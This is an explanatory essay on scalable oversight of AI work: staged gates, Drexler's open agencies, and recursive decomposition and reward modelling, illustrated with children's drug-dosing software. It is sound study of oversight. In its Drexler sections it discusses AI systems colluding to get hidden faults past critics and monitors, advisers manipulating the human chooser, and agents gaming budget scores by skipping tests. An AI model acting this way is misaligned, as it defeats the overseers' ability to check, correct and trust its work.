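# Checking AI work in stages: specification, design, execution and audit as a method of scalable oversight

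## The problem, and how checking in stages is meant to solve it

Checking in stages is a method of supervising AI work by dividing it into four stages. The specification states what the finished thing must and must not do. The design is the plan for meeting the specification. The execution produces the thing itself, such as a program or a report. In the audit, someone who did not make the thing examines it against the specification. Each stage ends in a written product, which a checker (a person, another AI system or an ordinary computer program) accepts or rejects before the next stage starts. The point at which work waits for the checker's approval is called a gate. Large engineering projects have run roughly this way for decades, and Eric Drexler's "open agencies" apply the arrangement to AI by giving planning, choosing, doing and auditing to separate roles.

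Checking AI work at each stage takes longer than reviewing only the final result. The argument for it is that a final review stops being reliable once the work is too long or too hard for the person who has to approve it.

### Why approving finished work fails

According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), most organisations that adopt AI coding tools start with the easier option of having an agent write the code and a person review it. The paper predicts that reviewers will end up approving code without properly checking it, because the code looks right, the tests pass, and the queue of unread work grows as the agent gets faster. This prediction is based on argument rather than measurement, but measurements of human reviewers give it some support.

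Length alone makes review less thorough. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests (bundles of proposed changes to a program, here each touching several files) from 182 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each additional file in a bundle cut the odds that a given file drew any comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files leave roughly 40% of the original odds. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, though, and the same study found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, measured directly whether reviewers found defects, by giving them code with known defects and switching the order of the files. For one of two kinds of defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first, while the order made no difference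 to the other kind.

The difficulty of checking is a separate problem, and more reading time does not solve it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a test in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

AI work may be harder to review than human work of the same quality. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, attributes this to developers training AI systems partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they overlook. On tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, approval is then no longer evidence that the work is correct. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the same mechanism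 applies to any system trained to please a reviewer with blind spots.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points instead, matched to how risky and reversible the action is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs misses too much, but calls for supervision during the run. Gates are a compromise, since the agent works alone between them and stops at each one.

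### Scalable oversight, and how to test it

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer reliably judge the work of a stronger or faster AI system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) require that the supervision stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. The two main alternatives to checking in stages are recursive decomposition and debate. Recursive decomposition, best known in the form of iterated amplification, splits a question until people can judge the parts. In debate, two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides.

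Any such method is hard to test, because an overseer who cannot tell whether the AI system's answer is right also cannot tell whether the method led to the right verdict. "Sandwiching" addresses this by having experts judge the result. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The non-experts then use the model, with the oversight method being tested, to do the task as reliably as they can. The experts give no help and only mark the result at the end. If the assisted non-experts come close to the experts' performance, the method has worked.

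Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version using the simplest available method, a chat with the model. On exam questions from many subjects, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, while the model at its best scored 66% by itself. On questions about a short story that they had five minutes to read, the figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. Experts were estimated to score 90% on the exam questions and about 94% on the story questions. People and model together did better than either alone, which was encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody can do for an overseer of new work, and they excluded the two participants, out of ten, who had beaten the model unaided. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When the group's combined vote on an exam question showed the highest possible confidence, it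 was wrong 19% of the time.

A later test had the opposite result. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on 75% of them. Participants scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data and found that, on the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. That pattern fits a strategy of answering what you know and deferring to the model on the rest. The strategy works only while people know things that the model does not, and there are fewer such things with every new model.

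### The four stages

In both experiments a weak judge faced a whole answer, whereas checking in stages lets the judge look at one stage at a time. This builds on existing habits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use software agents set limits beforehand, plan jointly with the agent, watch it run and review the results. Gates turn some of those habits into conditions that the work must meet before it can continue.

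Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to write software that calculates drug doses for children. A doctor will enter the child's weight and the drug, and the program will return a dose. The finished program will have about 20,000 lines of code, and the chief pharmacist, who has to approve it, does not program.

Under staged checking, the AI system first writes a specification, a document of perhaps a dozen pages that lists the drugs, the dose of each per kilogram of body weight, the largest single dose, and what the program must do when a weight is missing. The chief pharmacist and a children's doctor then check, without seeing any code, whether the document describes what the hospital needs, which they can judge better than a programmer could.

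Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to this stage. They start from two problems: users leave things out when they say what they want, and they cannot verify a long output afterwards. Their system breaks a vague request into a tree of small questions. The user picks or ranks options, or replies "don't know" or "don't care", and the answers shape both the later questions and the final requirements document. They tested the system on 37 websites, with an AI system playing the user, and scored each document by the share of the true requirements it met. With GPT-5 as writer, the question tree scored 67% against 50% for free conversation; with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 62% against 57%. One real non-expert, over ten cases, also got closer to the target as the questioning went on. These gains are useful, but even the best-scoring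 setup missed a third of what the user wanted. Zhou and colleagues scored the document because it is much easier to assess than finished software, a premise they took from the software-engineering literature and did not test.

Next comes the design, which for the hospital names the components (an entry form, a dose calculator, a table of drugs and a warning screen) and states what each passes to the others. A software engineer who did not write the design, or a separate AI system, reads it alongside the approved specification and checks that it covers every requirement and that the components fit together. Both documents are short enough to check line by line.

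In the execution stage, the AI system writes the code one component at a time. The checker sees one component, the part of the design that governs it, and its test results. Programs can do much of this checking, since the code either returns the expected dose in a test or does not, and an engineer or a reviewing AI system reads the rest. This should be easier than judging the whole program, because whoever checks the dose calculator needs to know only what it receives and what it must return, and can ignore the other 19,000 lines.

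The last stage is the audit. An auditor who had no part in the earlier work examines the finished program, the specification and, ideally, the records of the earlier gates, then writes a report that the hospital uses to decide whether to adopt the program. This is still the hardest of the four judgements, because the auditor has to assess the whole program. But the earlier gates should have left fewer faults to find, and the auditor can check the program against a list of requirements, whereas a reviewer with no specification could only judge whether it seemed good overall. The auditor can also run several hundred made-up patients through the program and compare the doses with hand calculations.

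In this scheme, people work mostly on specification and audit, the stages where the hospital's staff can contribute most. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) presents a similar view from philosophy. It divides an agent's run into specification, action and inspection, and predicts that effective supervision will move into the first and last of these.

### Two errors in the dosing software

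A gate can stop only the errors its checker can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command. Two errors in the hospital's software show why this matters.

Suppose the specification says that the program calculates with weight in kilograms, but in the design the entry form records pounds and passes that number to the dose calculator. A child of 20 kilograms weighs 44 pounds, so for a drug given at 10 milligrams per kilogram, the program would return 440 milligrams instead of the correct 200. The design checker compares the two documents, sees that the units differ, and sends the design back for a one-line fix. At the next gate the mistake would have been much harder to see, because the calculator, taken alone, correctly multiplies whatever number it receives by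 ten. Such a mistake is realistic. *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, an account of a hospital's ordering software for children's medicines, warns of unintended consequences in "a culture that thinks in pounds but doses in kilograms".

The other error is an omission. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, and a child whose kidneys work poorly needs a smaller dose or a longer gap between doses. Suppose every line of the specification is correct but it omits this adjustment, and the pharmacist and the doctor who read it don't notice. The design checker finds a place in the plan for every requirement, the tests return the specified doses, and the auditor ticks every item on the list. The program will overdose children with kidney disease even though everyone who checked it did their job properly.

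Only the check on the specification compares the work with what the hospital needs, because later checks compare it with the specification. A hospital could broaden the audit, for example by having the auditor run past patients' records through the program and show the doses to a kidney specialist, but that would go beyond an audit in the strict sense. Zhou and colleagues see a related danger in their own method, that early misunderstandings grow as the answers accumulate, and they say the method is not for safety-critical domains.

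### The arithmetic

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the gates could help. Suppose the specification, design and execution stages each have a 10% chance of introducing a serious error, independently of one another. If *s* is the probability that a given stage introduces a serious error that survives all the checks, the chance that the finished work contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)³.

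| Arrangement | *s* | At least one serious error |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.10 | 27.1% |
| Final audit that catches half | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 14.3% |
| Stage checks that catch 80%, then the audit; misses independent | 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 3.0% |
| The same, but the audit catches nothing that the stage checks missed | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 5.9% |
| Stage checks that catch only half, then the audit; misses independent | 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 7.3% |

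Part of the fall from 14.3% to 3.0% comes from checking twice instead of once. The bottom row shows that even if a stage is no easier to judge than the finished work, so that its checker also catches half, the risk still falls to 7.3%. The rest of the fall, from 7.3% to 3.0%, depends on the 80% catch rate, and so on the claim that parts are easier to judge than wholes.

Suppose every specification error is an omission like the missing kidney limit, which an audit against the specification can't detect. Then the chance of a surviving error is 2% for the specification and 1% for each of the other two stages, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99², or 4.0%. About half of the remaining risk is in the specification, which is a reason to spend the scarcest human attention there.

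### Four assumptions

These figures hold only if four things are true of the work and its checkers.

Decomposition is useful only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues set out this condition and call it an open question how far research on AI safety meets it. Some judgements stay just as hard after the work is divided, such as whether a dose suits a premature baby, which is as hard to judge in a specification as in a program. Smaller parts are not always easier to judge either. Rahman and colleagues found that pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, while very small and very large ones had higher rates. The very small ones may give the reviewer too little context.

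A handoff is what one stage passes to the next, and it must keep what matters, even though it is often a summary that replaces the full record. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a coding workflow in which the agent that executes a task receives only that task and a fixed paragraph on scope. This keeps the job small, but if the pharmacist voiced a doubt in conversation and nobody wrote it into the task, the doubt doesn't reach any later stage.

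Checkers must err independently, because correlated errors, the mistakes that different makers or checkers tend to share, raise the figure in the table from 3.0% to 5.9%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these correlations among nine AI models from seven model families as they judged whether one sentence follows from another. The number of effectively independent votes among *k* judges is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli found φ = 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Checkers at different gates read different documents, so Kohli's figure does not apply to them directly. But a hospital that lets one model write the specification, check the design and audit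 the result should expect something nearer 5.9%.

Checking parts separately works only if correct parts make a correct whole. Suppose the specification for a program that calculates children's drug doses caps a single dose at 400 milligrams. One component applies the cap, and another rounds the dose to the nearest whole tablet. Each component follows its part of the design and passes its check. But if the tablets are 250 milligrams each, the program rounds a capped dose of 400 milligrams to two tablets, and the child gets 500 milligrams, which is over the cap.

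## Drexler's open agencies: planning, choosing, doing and auditing as separate roles

The checks on the hospital's dosing software follow a pattern that Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed for AI in general. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI would look more like an economy of AI services than like the common picture of a single agent that makes its own plans and acts on them. He expected each service to do one kind of job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general-purpose agent could.

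Drexler's model of a safe service was machine translation. A good translation system requires knowledge of chemistry, sport and human motives, but its only task is to turn one text into another. For larger jobs, he described a chain of services, using engineering design as an example. A conversational system turns the client's wishes into an informal description. A second system turns that description into a technical specification, which it refines with the client. A design system then generates candidates, simulates them and scores them against the specification. Designs that survive screening and comparison may go into use, and experience with them informs later designs. Drexler pointed out that a single agent would have to do all of this too, but out of sight.

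Language models changed the form of the proposal more than its substance. Drexler named the arrangement in *The Open Agency Model* in February 2023. In an open agency, separate AI systems and people plan, choose, act and check, and the plans are written documents that others can read. The next month he began using the broader term "role architectures" for arrangements that assign AI systems to defined roles. In his January 2026 restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he keeps the same roles and argues that AI development has been moving this way, towards systems with many components and structured workflows.

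### The roles

Drexler's 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists the roles most plainly: AI models propose plans, people choose among them, specialised agents carry out the chosen plans, and monitors oversee the work.

At the hospital, several models would each write a design for the dosing program from the same request, and other models would criticise the designs. One design might store the drug table inside the program, while another might fetch it from the pharmacy's database so that a corrected dose takes effect everywhere at once. The hospital would discard most of this work, which hardly matters because language models need little compute to produce plans. Comparing the designs also makes faults easier to see. If four designs convert pounds to kilograms and the fifth doesn't, a critic has a reason to check the fifth more closely.

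The chief pharmacist then chooses, with advice from AI systems that point out problems and explain the options. Drexler expects people to keep this role because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. But an adviser can manipulate the pharmacist, and his 2019 report proposes to prevent this through what developers reward in training. Let *p* be the probability that the pharmacist accepts a plan, and *V* the plan's value if it is carried out. If developers reward the adviser for actual results, and a rejected plan produces nothing, its expected reward is *p* × *V*, which it can raise by overselling the plan. If they reward it for *V* alone, it gains nothing by overselling. But somebody has to measure *V*, and if that person can't judge the plan, the adviser can again gain by overselling it. Drexler also warned that competition between developers could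 favour appealing advice over good advice.

Once the pharmacist has chosen, specialised agents carry out the design in small steps, each with a deadline and a budget. The agent that writes the dose calculator might get two hours of computing time and invented patient records but no access to real ones. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* presents such limits as a reason not to expect power-seeking, since an agent that has to finish on time and within budget does better by using fewer resources.

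Monitors, which are also AI systems, check spending, progress and compliance against the plan and report to people, who can change the plan. This monitoring happens during the work, unlike the audit in the four-stage scheme. Such oversight is also Drexler's approach to corrigibility, the problem of whether an AI system will let people correct it. Drexler grants that an agent with its own goal may resist changes to it. In an open agency, the goal is a prompt that people can rewrite, and a sensible plan already includes steps for revision.

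### Strong models in limited roles

Drexler's proposal limits the task, information and permissions that a system receives, not its ability. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and a model of any ability could fill any of the roles, or all of them.

A strong model acting as a critic, with broad knowledge of children's medicine, could help catch an omission like the missing kidney adjustment by objecting that the specification itself is dangerous. Drexler's 2019 report similarly proposes using AI models of human concerns to keep designers from overlooking important considerations. However, a planner capable of spotting such a gap would also be able to hide one.

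### Why the parts would not conspire

Drexler argues that people can trust an organisation without trusting each of its members. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares open agencies to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, even though no single person understood everything involved. In an open agency, planners compete to have their plans chosen, critics look for faults in the plans, and monitors report to people, so a dishonest planner has to get past rival planners, critics and monitors. The comparison makes the idea plausible, but inspectors in a space agency are about as intelligent as the engineers, whereas a pharmacist supervising advanced AI may be less intelligent than the AI.

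The argument also fails if the AI systems cooperate against the people they work for. In 2019, Drexler listed the conditions that make such collusion easier or harder, and a later version of the list in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds a condition on communication. He argues that developers have practical reasons, apart from safety, to choose arrangements that make collusion harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Practical choice that makes it harder |
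|---|---|---|
| Few systems take part | Many take part | Use several competing planners |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can ruin it | Use several critics, any of which can expose a fault |
| The systems are similar | They have different histories and opposed aims | Have some systems propose and others criticise |
| They communicate freely | They communicate through few channels | Connect only the parts that need each other's output |
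| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone | Use fixed models that keep no memory between problems |
| They all know the circumstances | They lack this shared knowledge | Give each system only what its task requires |

The similarity of the systems matters a great deal. Suppose a planner hides a fault in the dosing program and each of four critics has a 50% chance of reporting it. If the critics act independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If they are copies of one model and always respond alike, the chance is 50%, the same as with one critic.

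The researcher Adam Jermyn said in an online discussion that he thought collusion between copies of an AI system was reasonably likely and that he knew of no way to prevent it. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler agreed that copies will give identical answers to identical inputs, including deceptive answers. His remedy is to use systems that differ from one another. This is harder than it sounds, since Kohli's judges had different origins and did not collude, but still shared many mistakes.

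Some people expect superintelligent systems to infer that others like them exist and to cooperate without communicating. Drexler replied that systems this perceptive would also infer that the others include critics and competitors unlike themselves, and would see that deception is risky. His reply assumes that the critics have different aims. Giving a model the role of critic doesn't guarantee that, and developers have no fully reliable way to confirm a model's aims.

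Drexler and Jermyn also disagreed about what the argument has to prove. Drexler set out to refute the claim that all advanced AI systems would collude, so he needs only some arrangements in which they would not, and examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him. Jermyn found this standard unhelpful, because people deciding which approach to pursue need to know how likely each is to succeed. For anyone running an actual project, Jermyn is right. The hospital has to know whether its own planner and critics would collude, and it can't learn that from a proof that other systems would not.

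### Too much intelligence in one role

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published one objection in July 2022, before the name "open agency" existed. It appeared in a set of short dialogues in which he responded to imaginary versions of other researchers, and he warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of their views. He told his imaginary Drexler that AI systems split into services would either miss "the heart of intelligence" and be irrelevant, or leave "enough AGI [artificial general intelligence] in one of your siloes" to bring back the whole alignment problem, which is the problem of getting a powerful system to pursue what people intend.

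The real Drexler replied later, when the passage came up in a discussion of David Dalrymple's open agency architecture, a related proposal that relies on machine-checked proofs. He attributed the passage to "GTP-Nate", apparently thinking a language model had written it in imitation of Soares. He said Soares's criticism confused AI services with the argument about collusion, which makes "no assumption that intelligence must be limited".

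So Drexler accepts that one role may be filled by a very capable system, and relies on the other roles to limit the damage if its aims are bad. How well they can limit it depends on which role the system fills. A misaligned agent that writes one component on a fixed budget has few opportunities to do harm. A misaligned planner has more, because other agents will carry out its plan, and the plan may include a harm that neither the critics nor the pharmacist can see. Separating the roles replaces the problem of aligning the planner with the problem of checking its plans, which helps mainly where a plan is easier to check than to write.

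Soares also expected undivided systems to become dangerously capable before people working with divided ones could prevent a catastrophe. If he is right about the timing, even a well-run open agency would not protect people from an agent that someone else had built.

### Well-behaved parts in a badly behaved whole

Commenters on Drexler's 2023 post raised further objections. One pointed out that companies of good people can still do harm, and that organisations can defend their goals as stubbornly as any individual. Another expected the members of an open agency to face heavy pressure to obtain larger budgets.

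Something like this could happen at the hospital without any bad intent. Suppose the hospital scores its coding agents on finishing within budget and its monitor on reporting progress accurately. The agents skip the slow tests on rare cases, such as premature babies, and the monitor truthfully reports that the project is on schedule. They all score well, but nobody has tested the doses for the most fragile patients.

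A commenter who defended the proposal argued that deception leaves a record in the logs, and that people will stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them. This may discourage lying, but the hospital's logs would contain no lies. Drexler had conceded part of the problem in 2019, when he wrote that AI-driven processes across a society would tend to advance goals such as acquiring resources even if no single agent pursued them. He called for further study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a system of services.

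### Thirty-two bits of preference

Another comment on Drexler's post estimated how little information people contribute by choosing among proposals. Picking one of *N* proposals conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a pharmacist who picks one of eight designs conveys at most three bits. The commenter thought it would hardly be practical to read more than four billion proposals, which limits the choice to about 32 bits. A serious plan contains kilobytes of information, or many thousands of bits, so the choice determines very little of it.

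The commenter suggested replacing the single choice with repeated feedback. A model generates two proposals, a person says which is better, and the model uses the answer to produce the next pair. Four billion proposals make two billion pairs, so the comparisons yield up to two billion bits of information.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out everything else people tell the system, including the goal and any reasons they give for rejecting a plan. The sentence "Children with kidney disease need lower doses" alone carries more than 32 bits. Models also learn a good deal during training about what people want, so the choice doesn't have to supply all of that information. A veto can stop a dangerous plan even though it conveys at most one bit.

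Still, the objection weakens the case for using competing proposals to find out what people want. If all eight designs leave out the kidney adjustment, choosing the best one will not add it. Drexler's 2019 report describes a more promising method, in which the design system questions the client and explains the options. The question tree that Zhou and colleagues tested does much the same.

### Budgets and written plans for single agents

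Drexler contrasted open agencies, which have written plans and limited budgets, with single agents whose plans may be hidden and whose goals may have no limit. A commenter called this a straw man because developers can give a single agent a budget and have it write out its plan. The commenter added that a written plan is not enough in either case, and that developers should also examine the model's internal activity during planning for evidence that the plan isn't deceptive.

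The objection is valid but incomplete, and developers who use software agents already work this way. A single agent still can't provide an independent check, because the same system writes the plan, carries it out and reports on the result. If the hospital added a second system to review the plan and a third to audit the program, it would have built most of an open agency.

### What the proposal leaves open

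Drexler describes the roles and how they relate, and leaves most of the details to whoever builds the system. He doesn't say how many critics a project needs, how different they have to be, how to measure the difference, or what the pharmacist should do when they disagree. He also doesn't give any role the specific job of approving the specification.

It is also uncertain how much computing an open agency would need and how fast it could act. A commenter who supported the idea guessed that it would take 10 to 20 times as much computing as a single system. People are also slow, so for emergencies Drexler suggests that they approve flexible strategies in advance or make "a quick, gut choice" from a menu of good options. A gut choice involves little checking, so safety in an emergency would depend on whoever drew up the menu.

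Drexler argues for the proposal but reports no experiment that compares an open agency with a single agent on the same task. A small test of the collusion argument would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could secretly reward a planner for getting a fault past its critics, then vary how many critics there are, how similar they are and whether they can communicate with the planner. If Drexler is right, the critics should catch more faults when there are more of them and they are more varied, and fewer when the planner can communicate with them.

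## Recursive decomposition: splitting a question until people can judge the parts

Recursive decomposition divides a question into smaller questions, whereas Drexler's roles and the four stages divide a job by the kind of work involved. A person who can't answer a question splits it, then splits any parts that are still too hard, until somebody can answer each remaining question directly. The answers are then combined to answer the questions they were split from, and so on up to the original question.

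The research organisation Ought calls the general idea "factored cognition", in which many people or AI systems solve a hard problem through small contributions, mostly without knowing what the whole problem is. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment about the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could answer many more if you could also hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you see their answers at once. If every copy had 100 assistants too, the lowest level would have 10,000 people, and you could answer more still. Nobody knows which questions would remain unanswerable however many levels you added.

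### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification turns this thought experiment into a way of training a model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it with a person, H, and a model, X, that learns to answer questions. A cycle has four steps, which in practice run in parallel:

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help. A copy of X answers it. After several subquestions, H combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
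2. A second model, H′, studies records of these sessions and learns to imitate H, both in choosing subquestions and in combining replies. H then has to do far fewer sessions in person.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions in the same way.
4. X trains on these questions and answers until it can give the answers directly, without subquestions. The improved X then answers the subquestions in the next cycle.

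At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to answer those. H can then leave easy subquestions to X and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. If H asks five subquestions for each question and every cycle adds one level, after four cycles X approximates a tree with 5⁴, or 625, questions on its lowest level.

This process has no answer key, so what counts as a good answer depends on how H splits the questions and combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Copies of X could estimate building costs, forecast delays and look for groups of passengers whom each design would serve badly. Somebody still has to weigh cost against delay, and the hope is that X also learns how to do this from H. The split doesn't have to be efficient. Even if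 ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from their answers.

Christiano and colleagues discard the tree of subquestions after training, and the trained model, X, may reach its answers in a quite different way, which makes it harder to supervise. A hospital that used such a model would get an answer with no record of small checks behind it. To get that record, the hospital would have to split the question again for the particular program it wants to approve.

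### Is the dosing program correct?

Suppose the AI system has written all 20,000 lines of the children's dosing software, and the chief pharmacist asks whether the program is correct. Part of the tree might look like this:

- Is this program correct?
  - Does it return a safe dose for every child?
    - Does it calculate the dose from the right weight?
      - Does the dose function expect kilograms?
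      - Which unit does the entry form send?
    - Can any later step push the dose over its cap?
  - Does it refuse to give a dose when the weight is missing?

The person asked about the dose function needs to see perhaps ten lines of code, and can answer "yes" without knowing that the program is for children. Someone else reads the code for the entry form and answers "pounds". Both answers are true and neither is alarming on its own, so the error shows up one level higher, when someone compares them.

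The tree can also reach the kidney adjustment that the specification left out, but only if someone asks a question that leads there. "Does it return a safe dose for every child?" could lead to "Which children need a different dose from others of the same weight?", and a children's doctor would probably mention kidney disease. If the pharmacist had first asked whether the program meets its specification, even a perfect tree would have answered "yes" and missed the omission.

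There are only a few stages, and they follow the order in which people and AI systems do the work. The branches of a tree depend on the question instead, so they can mix points about the specification, the design and the code, and can go ten levels deep on units but only one on missing weights. This makes a tree better for pursuing a particular doubt, but stages save more work, since the design gate would have caught the problem with pounds before anybody wrote the entry form. Reviewers can also combine the two, for example by using a tree to check the code at the execution gate.

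Splitting a question through many levels takes a lot of time. If each question at the bottom covers 20 lines, checking the program takes 1,000 of these questions, or about 83 hours at five minutes each. AI systems would have to answer most of them, which is why Christiano and colleagues put so much effort into training X.

### Helpers that assist in judging

In recursive reward modelling, the helpers assist a person in judging a finished piece of work, whereas in iterated amplification they answer parts of the question. In ordinary reward modelling, people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Its predictions serve as the reward for training the first model. This fails when people can't rate the outputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving the raters help from AI systems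 that people have already trained on easier tasks.

People train a first system, A₁, without assistance. A₁ then helps them evaluate the work of A₂, A₂ helps them evaluate A₃, and so on. The paper's example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Rating a novel means reading all of it, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers in the usual way. The pharmacist would still rate the dosing software, but one helper might list every unit the program uses, and another might explain in plain English what happens when a doctor leaves the weight blank.

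The paper compares this with logical formulas. In ordinary reward modelling, a system proposes some work *x*, and a person decides whether a condition φ(*x*) holds. With a helper, people can handle problems of the form ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*), meaning "there is an *x* such that φ holds for every *y*". Let *x* be the dosing program and *y* a patient. A₂ writes a program, A₁ searches for a patient who would get the wrong dose, and the pharmacist only has to work out one dose by hand, which is a much smaller job than reading the program. This depends on A₁ being good at the search, because a weak helper's failure to find such a patient is very little evidence that the program is correct.

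Leike and colleagues point out that the chain could fail if the split leaves out something that matters, because the system in training may do anything at all with an aspect that nobody rates. For example, if no helper considers premature babies, nothing in the reward discourages dangerous doses for them. One remedy they suggest is to have one AI system propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for what the first left out.

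The other worry is that small mistakes by A₁ may lead to larger mistakes by A₂. If the errors stay bounded, one can argue by induction that the whole chain is safe, because the first system is sound and each sound system produces another. Leike and colleagues left open whether the errors do stay bounded. Later evidence is not encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises 2025 experiments with four oversight games, in which every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. A chain with smaller steps between systems may do better, but it needs more systems.

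### The early experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks. In one, the model saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to give an item's position after many shuffles. This question can be split because doing 2*k* shuffles is the same as doing *k* shuffles twice. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computing per question as direct training.

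This showed that the cycle can work without collapsing, which was not obvious, because the model learns from answers it helped to produce. The experiments did not test tasks that are hard to split, since a short program did H's job and the researchers chose tasks for which such a program exists. They wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

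Ought tested decomposition with people in a 2018 relay experiment, in which programmers worked in sequence on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each had ten minutes on a puzzle, then left their code and notes to a newcomer. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Ought counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work in all, and the programmers solved four of the puzzles.

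Some players inherited ten pages of notes and spent most of their turn reading. In the longest chain, a one-line bug lasted until the 41st player, because ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough to find it. Players got further when the previous player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Debugging was hard to hand over this way because finding a bug often requires understanding both the puzzle and the code.

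The low score isn't strong evidence against decomposition. Players varied a lot in skill, some couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and most had little practice at working this way. The relay was also a chain of handoffs rather than a tree, so the score is at least as much evidence about the summaries passed between stages as about decomposition.

Ought's other trials did use trees. Groups of seven to ten people met for seven one-hour sessions. In six, they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and that the trials had probably not reached the difficult part of the problem.

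Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied decomposition to a task people care about, summarising whole books. They split each book into an average of about 200 passages and had a version of GPT-3 summarise each one. The model then summarised batches of summaries, and repeated this until one summary of the whole book remained. At every level, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model trained on both. These people judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, so they never had to read the book. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

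For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events. Ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any separate step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary.

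For example, a model summarizing a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand wrote that it was a proposal of marriage. The chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage. A rater one level up would see a marriage proposal in the input and accept a summary that repeated it. Someone who suspects the error can trace it back down the tree to the original passage, which is an advantage over a summary written in one go.

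Wu and colleagues thought some material might be impossible to split. In a detective story, a detail may matter only because of something that happens 200 pages later. A character's growing resentment may appear in many small remarks, none important enough to include in a chapter summary. Software has the same problem when small roundings in many functions, each acceptable alone, add up to a fault.

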